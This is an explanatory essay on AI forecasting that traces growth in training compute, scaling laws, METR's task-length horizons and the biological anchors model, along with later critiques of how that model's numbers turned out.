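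On the low estimate, hardware had stopped being scarce long before. Grace calculated that running as many operations as Moravec estimated for a human brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015, and that in about 2009 the cost had fallen below the pay of a person earning $100 an hour. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch's average performance per dollar, those chips can do about 5 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second, as many as 50,000 brains on Bostrom's high estimate.

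## Measured trends in AI systems: training compute, scaling and task length

A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's power in 2005, but nobody knew how to program it to think. The programs that later came closest were neural networks, which get their abilities from training. A network starts with random internal settings called parameters, and a training program adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples. Forecasters therefore turned from the speed of the best computer to training compute, the total amount of computation used to train one model. More recently they have also extrapolated the length of the tasks that models complete, as a measure of what the models can do.

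### AlexNet and the transformer

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained to recognise objects in photographs. In 2012 it won a contest on the ImageNet collection of images. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its general design and training method, backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. The difference was mostly scale. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two GPUs made for video games.

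Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated AlexNet's training compute in two ways in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They counted the operations in the network, and they multiplied the speed of the GPUs by the training time:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

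The 2 comes from counting each multiplication and addition separately. The 3 accounts for the extra work of correcting the parameters after each answer, and 0.33 is the fraction of their top speed that the GPUs probably reached.

AlexNet's GPUs worked at about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. A computer that matched his estimate could have finished the training in under an hour and a half, and such computers had existed for seven years. Hardware was necessary for AlexNet, but researchers also had to discover that a large network trained on many examples would beat programs with hand-designed features. That discovery gave them a reason to pay for more computation.

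The transformer, which researchers at Google described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), made it easier to use that computation. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so adding processors helped little. During training, a transformer works on all the words of a passage at once and calculates how strongly each should affect the others. A GPU can divide this work among its cores. OpenAI later calculated that the transformer beat an older network called seq2seq at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute.

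The first transformer was a modest project. Training it took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations by OpenAI's estimate, some fifteen times as many as AlexNet. It matters for forecasts because developers could keep building larger versions.

### How fast training compute has grown

Amodei and Hernandez published the first widely read study of the trend in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They examined 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had followed Moore's law and doubled every two years, they wrote, it would have grown only sevenfold. An earlier wording, which AI Impacts preserved, used the popular eighteen-month version of Moore's law instead of the strict two-year one and gave a twelvefold increase, still far below the measured growth.

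Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a much larger sample of 123 systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law. It then doubled about every six months. From late 2015, companies also trained a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for these large models doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues chose which models to put in this group partly by intuition, and said other readings of the data were possible.

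| Study | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, later addition | Older results, 1959 to 2012 | About 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 systems, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems, from 2012 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large systems, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
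| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which estimates growth at a factor of five a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a factor of 4.4 a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2025 would have been about 50,000 times as large as the largest one that Epoch knows of. AlphaGo Zero was far above the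 trend for its time, so a trend line ending there was bound to be too steep.

Over a longer period the growth looks much steadier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is a billion times AlexNet's total:

5 × 10²⁶ / 5 × 10¹⁷ = 10⁹

A billionfold increase over 13 years is thirty doublings, or one every 5.2 months, the same as Epoch's figure for recent language models. Over the same period, doubling every 24 months would have given an increase of about 90 times, and doubling every 18 months about 400 times. A 2012 forecast that training compute would grow in line with Moore's law would therefore have been too low by a factor of at least two million.

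### Where the extra computation came from

Training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. A run the size of Grok 4's would need roughly 175,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs if it took 100 days and the GPUs reached a third of their top speed, as AlexNet's did.

| | AlexNet | Run of Grok 4's size | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of one chip, operations per second | 1.58 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 630 times |
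| Length of the run | 5.5 days | 100 days | 18 times |
| Number of chips | 2 | 175,000 | 88,000 times |

Chip speed increased a little more than Moore's law would suggest, but an H100 is much more expensive than a gaming card and reaches its speed using lower-precision numbers. Nearly all the rest of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips.

Epoch AI has measured the same three factors for leading models since 2018. Each year the hardware became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, and runs became 1.53 times as long. More chips account for about 40% of the growth in compute and longer runs for about a third. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If they had done so since AlexNet, its five and a half days of training would already have become almost four years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*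 describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth of five times a year would fall to about three times.

Training compute outran Moore's law mainly because developers spent more money on additional chips and longer runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, counting only the share of the hardware's useful life that each run used up. Epoch AI now estimates a factor of 3.5 a year. Since compute grows fivefold a year, this growth in spending leaves a factor of about 1.4 for cheaper computation, which is close to the measured improvement in price-performance.

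Moravec's assumption about budgets held for a long time but eventually failed. In 1998 he could see no reason to devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to AI. Twenty years later, Amodei and Hernandez still believed that the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars. They argued that spending could rise because companies already used most of their neural-network hardware to run models for customers, and so could afford far larger fleets for training, and because the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 each, the 175,000 GPUs in the table would cost $4.5 billion.

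Bostrom's doubts about backpropagation were partly right. Training time does increase dramatically with the size of the network. For a transformer, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. If developers make a network ten times as large and give it ten times as much text, they need a hundred times as much computation. They simply paid for it. Bostrom had also wondered where a network would get the detailed feedback that backpropagation needs. For AlexNet, people had labelled the photographs by hand. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the text already contains the right answer, so developers could use billions of pages that nobody had labelled.

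### What the scaling experiments found

Paying for larger runs made sense because their results were predictable, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and varied the network's shape and the length of training. After each run they measured the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

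The shape of the network made little difference. The loss depended on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute, and it followed a power law in each. When developers choose the best size of model for their budget, the law for compute is roughly

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a million times as much halves it. The returns are poor, but they were so regular that developers could estimate the results of a large run from small ones.

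Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to split extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times as much compute, they advised a model more than five times as large and almost twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. They thought the earlier team had underestimated the results of training on less text because it planned every run as if it would be the same length.

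They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters and had used about as much compute, but it had seen only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

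loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word that people write. Kaplan and colleagues had found a real regularity, but the correction showed that part of it reflected how they trained their models. Other such laws may have the same problem.

A forecaster can combine a scaling law with the growth in compute. With compute growing fivefold each year, the 2020 law implies that the loss will fall by about 8% a year. To turn this into a date for human-level AI, the forecaster must also know how low the loss has to be, and the experiments don't show that. Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec applies here too.

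Abilities can also appear much more suddenly than the loss falls. If a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, this rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. Someone who saw only whole answers would see a useless model become reliable, even though its accuracy per digit improved gradually. Predicting when a model will be able to do a task requires knowing the task's small steps and how accurate each must be. That is easy for multiplication, but nobody can list these for running a company or doing original research.

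### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability more directly. Its best-known chart shows the length of tasks that models can complete, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express compares the chart's influence with that of Moore's law. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

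METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

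Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that probability is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works on the tasks. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

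Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been around four months.

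The journalist Timothy B. Lee listed rounded horizons for several models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column of the table is calculated from those horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
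| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The final figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the length of task a model can complete, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest ones. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

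### What follows from extrapolating the horizon

Kwa and colleagues forecast that, if their results carried over to real software work, by about 2030 AI would be able to do many tasks that take people a month. The calculation has the same form as Moravec's, with a month of work as the target instead of the brain's computing power. The next table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours.

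| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval | May 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours, METR's estimate | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours, the high end | June 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

These dates are much closer together than those based on estimates of the brain, because the target is only a few doublings away. But a month-long software task is a much more modest target than human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. No one knows what horizon on this kind of task would correspond to either, or whether any would.

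The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by reanalysing data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

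The dates suggest that the recent acceleration did not come from models passing through an easy stretch of the scale. Models crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling about every six months. The horizon grew faster afterwards, when each doubling should have been harder. The acceleration may still be partly noise, because the longest horizons are so uncertain.

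### Benchmark tasks and real work

Tasks that a computer can mark leave out much of what people do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR had already listed some ways its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other people or AI agents, they rarely limit resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. The people METR timed also started each task with little background knowledge, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project.

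These objections affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every task took an experienced employee a fifth as long, all the horizons would shrink to a fifth and the doubling time would stay the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer's ordinary interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI would need the slowest of those trends rather than the one for software.

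In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave figures from real work inside an AI company. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, improved as follows:

| Time a person would need | Estimated success in March | Estimated success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents succeeded half the time only at tasks of roughly two or three hours, although months earlier METR's benchmark had put the best models beyond 16 hours. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

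Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluded from these data that benchmark forecasts are badly misleading. He estimated that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly since June than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

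OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks suggest faster growth. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. Between those months, the rate at a given length rose by a little over twenty points, equivalent to two doublings of task length in seven months. That is about the same pace as on METR's benchmark. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved.

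The two results are compatible. An 80% success standard is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by unclear instructions or broken tools. If such problems cause 15% of tasks to fail, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Naam adjusted for this and says his conclusion still holds. He is clearly right that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do unsupervised in a real job. Whether the gap is widening depends on how much reliability the job requires.

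METR has since moved towards tasks that need more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains its latest measurements, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Training them to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

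Training compute has also become a less complete guide to progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside. Scores on the company's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a forecast based on training compute alone would have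 missed a near doubling in the rate of progress at a leading developer.

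## The biological anchors model of 2020 and how its numbers turned out

A forecaster who extrapolates training compute also has to estimate how much would be enough. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate this, and her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She warned that the draft might contain errors and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she said she had focused more on the model's structure than on its numbers.

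Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whereas Moravec had tried to predict when a computer would match the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places her work in the same tradition as Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, divides the question into how much compute a transformative model would require and how much a developer could afford. Cotra first estimated the requirement with the algorithms of 2020, as a probability distribution over many orders of magnitude. She then projected three quantities year by year. A transformative model becomes affordable when

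operations per dollar × dollars spent × gain from algorithms since 2020 ≥ operations required in 2020

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within the computing power available by then. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody can draw the line showing how the computing power AI requires falls as knowledge grows. Cotra drew one by starting from a biological estimate and assuming that algorithmic progress reduces it at a steady rate.

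### The anchors and their weights

Cotra used six estimates of the requirement, which she called anchors, and gave them weights that add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

| Anchor | What determines the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network comparable to the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
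| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to mature, it performs 10²⁴ operations in that time. By 2020, training GPT-3 had already taken more than a tenth of that, yet the model was nowhere near transformative, so Cotra gave this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor is the largest, at about 10⁴¹ operations. More than 90% of them took place in nematodes, tiny worms that have very few neurons but exist in enormous numbers.

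Most of the weight is on the neural network anchors. They assume a network that does about as much computation as the brain for each second of experience. For a language model, a second of experience is the time it takes to process the three or four words that a person reads in a second. The requirement is then

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per piece of feedback × pieces of feedback

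Cotra estimated the last factor from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size. The middle factor, the horizon, is how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance during training. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, whereas it might take a year when a model learns to run a company. Going from a horizon of one minute to one year raises the training compute required about 500,000-fold, and nobody knew which kind of training a transformative model would need.

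Cotra mixed the six distributions according to their weights. David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of this mixing. Whether mixing is appropriate depends on how the estimates are related. Suppose two equally uncertain methods put the requirement at 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰. If both are noisy measurements of the same number, a statistician would combine them into a single estimate near 10³⁵, more certain than either. If only one method can be right, the answer is near 10³⁰ or near 10⁴⁰, and 10³⁵ is unlikely. Cotra's anchors are mostly rival theories of how training works, so mixing them was reasonable, but the median of a mixture can fall at a value that none of the theories favours.

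### From 2050 to the early 2040s

To estimate how much computation people could afford, Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025, then double every two years until it hit a ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years.

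In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra summarised the result as a roughly 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors* gives more of the distribution, with 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In the 2022 update, Ajeya Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate research, and thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. She attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to events. The date moved in the right direction, but not because she raised her estimate of algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be the model's largest error.

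Her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 in a report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his version, AI systems help to improve software, cut the price of computation and attract spending before they can do everything a person can. Davidson estimated that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In the model, progress across this gap speeds up as AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms.

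*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. Without help from AI, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take about seven years if it grew 3.6 times a year. Davidson's model is one of the few that calculate the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, which I. J. Good and Bostrom had only argued about. His extension of the biological anchors model also moved the median for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

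### Growth in effective compute, expected and measured

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the comparison to Cotra's report. All figures in the table are growth factors per year. The expected growth in training compute is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic progress.

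| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their error on algorithmic progress was much larger and accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

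Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year gives a 2,200-fold increase, and growth of 10.7 times gives a 1.5-million-fold one. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or from 10²³ to 10³⁵ operations. The time needed to cross it is

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
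|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The date in the first row is earlier than Cotra's median because she didn't expect growth of 3.6 times a year to last. Her assumptions imply growth of about 2.5 times a year once spending doubles only every two years. If growth is 3.6 times a year until 2025 and 2.5 times a year afterwards, the crossing happens in about 2049.

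The measured rates can't stay constant for long either. At 3.6 times a year, training compute would grow about three-million-fold over the twelve years to 2032. If computation gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, that accounts for a factor of 50, and developers would have to spend 60,000 times as much to cover the rest. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, so a run in 2032 would cost a few hundred billion. Longer runs can't account for much of the growth, because Epoch AI expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

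Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which take compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviews past advances and concludes that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The transformer, for example, beats older designs in large models but does worse in small ones. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, a forecast that extends both at their recent rates counts some of the same growth twice.

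### How Crox got to 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch's numbers. But by Crox's own account, replacing the original growth rate of 2.5 times a year with the measured rate of about 12 moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also had to change the requirement.

Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson's curve relates the share of tasks that AI can do to the effective compute needed to train it, so the guess sets the position of the 2024 systems on the curve. This lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The guess alone moved the date of full automation to 2032, or to late 2028 when combined with the new growth rates. Crox then assumed that growth would slow as costs rose.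 His three scenarios put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, with a mean of 2030.

About half of the shift from 2040 therefore depends on a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox cited tests by METR and interviews with researchers for his figure, but acknowledged that it was hard to establish and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the result substantially. His rerun is good evidence that the old growth rates were too low, but weaker evidence for the 2030 forecast.

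Davidson knew about the faster growth when he presented his model. He estimated that effective compute had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade, including a factor of about 2.5 from algorithms. He warned that progress towards human-level AI might be different. He didn't expect the recent growth in spending to continue, which was reasonable in early 2023 but proved wrong for the next few years.

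### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's model had four main parts, and she wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source on the subject was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019, retrained each until it matched AlexNet, and measured the computation needed. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. An older study by Katja Grace found halving times of 13 to 36 months in six other fields.

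Cotra chose a slower rate than the AlexNet study because researchers had worked directly on these benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 explains only about three tenths of the gap between her figure and 3.0, again on a logarithmic scale, and the rest is the difference between the AlexNet study's 1.7 and 3.0.

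Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings. Hernandez and Brown also reported faster progress in translation, where the transformer's 61-fold advantage over a network from three years earlier works out to an almost fourfold gain each year. Cotra could have given this case more weight, though one comparison between two systems would have been a weak basis for a forecast reaching to 2100.

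Later estimates mostly agree on three or four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them:

| Source | Estimate | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given performance halves every 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | A guess for current progress | about 4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Derived from the falling price of using models | about 3 times |

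These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), studied the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, not of training one. They divided out the falling price of hardware, and they used only models that anyone can download so that price competition would not distort the result. They also counted the whole cost of completing a benchmark. Newer models often cost less per word but write many more words before answering, so the price per word exaggerates the improvement.

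More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, in which the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. With training compute also growing 3.6 times a year, a tenfold annual fall would mean that the two together cover the twelve orders of magnitude in less than eight years, by the beginning of 2028.

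Estimates of efficiency gains can be high because of the model chosen as the starting point. Some developers have trained models, such as Grok 3, with a great deal of compute and relatively inefficient methods. When another developer matches such a model with far less compute, part of the apparent gain only makes up for the first developer's inefficiency. For Cotra's purpose, the relevant rate is how quickly the most efficient developers improve.

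### Dependence on Moore's law and on fixed values

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an absurd requirement such as rerunning evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied that forecasts always have such background assumptions, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from them. He added that the world seems on course to reach human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down.

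The equation above can test how much the forecast depends on cheaper hardware. Suppose prices had stopped falling in 2020 and everything else had continued. Losing a factor of 1.4 a year delays the crossing from 22 years to 29 at Cotra's expected growth rate, and from 12 years to less than 14 at the measured rate. So nostalgebraist had found a real weakness in forecasts that put the crossing in the 2040s and 2050s. By then spending would have reached its ceiling, and only cheaper hardware and better algorithms could keep effective compute growing. The objection has much less force against a date around 2030, because developers can reach the required compute by spending more.

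He also pointed out in passing that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. This was the better criticism, because it would have led a reader in 2020 to look hardest at the estimate of algorithmic progress, which later caused most of the error.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for safety, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident. Cotra had used a distribution for the computing requirement but single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. Her spreadsheet let readers try other values, but the published forecast didn't include that uncertainty. In the simplified calculation, varying algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 moves the date from 2042 to 2033, even with the anchors held fixed. Hobbhahn, who had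 two more years of data, also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

A distribution would have helped only if it included the right answer, and careful people might have made it too narrow or put it in the wrong place. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, chose values for Cotra's model. When researchers ran the model with those values, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra, and their values produced later dates than hers.

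A more suspicious explanation came up in the discussion of Alexander's post: a date in the 2050s may have seemed respectable, and Cotra would have unintentionally adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had only one suitable study to use. But her 2022 update changed several other assumptions and got a date ten years earlier, so the model did leave room for judgement. There is no evidence that she aimed at a particular date, but the median depends on so many choices that it is a weaker result than the calculation behind it suggests.

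### Whether a change of method made the anchors irrelevant

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods long before 2050, which would make any estimate based on the neural networks of 2020 irrelevant. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of the dispute, he compared this to Go. Someone in 2006 could have calculated how much computing power the Go programs of the day would need to beat the best players, but that calculation would not have predicted AlphaGo, which used different methods. He also said that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another biological estimate that put AGI thirty years away.

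That last prediction has done badly so far. Cotra's median was thirty years away in 2020 and eighteen in 2022. Davidson's was twenty years away in 2023, and Crox's mean was five in 2025. The same family of models has given steadily nearer dates as people updated the inputs with newer measurements.

On the main point, Alexander argued that no such change of method had happened by early 2026. Developers were still training neural networks, mostly transformers, and more effective compute still improved them predictably. He acknowledged one relevant break in the trend, in 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models, which use much more computation to work through a problem at length before answering. He thought this change was too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

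Critics of his defence replied that this was just the kind of development Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress still sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the critics on the timing. The best score on Epoch's index of model ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers focused more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

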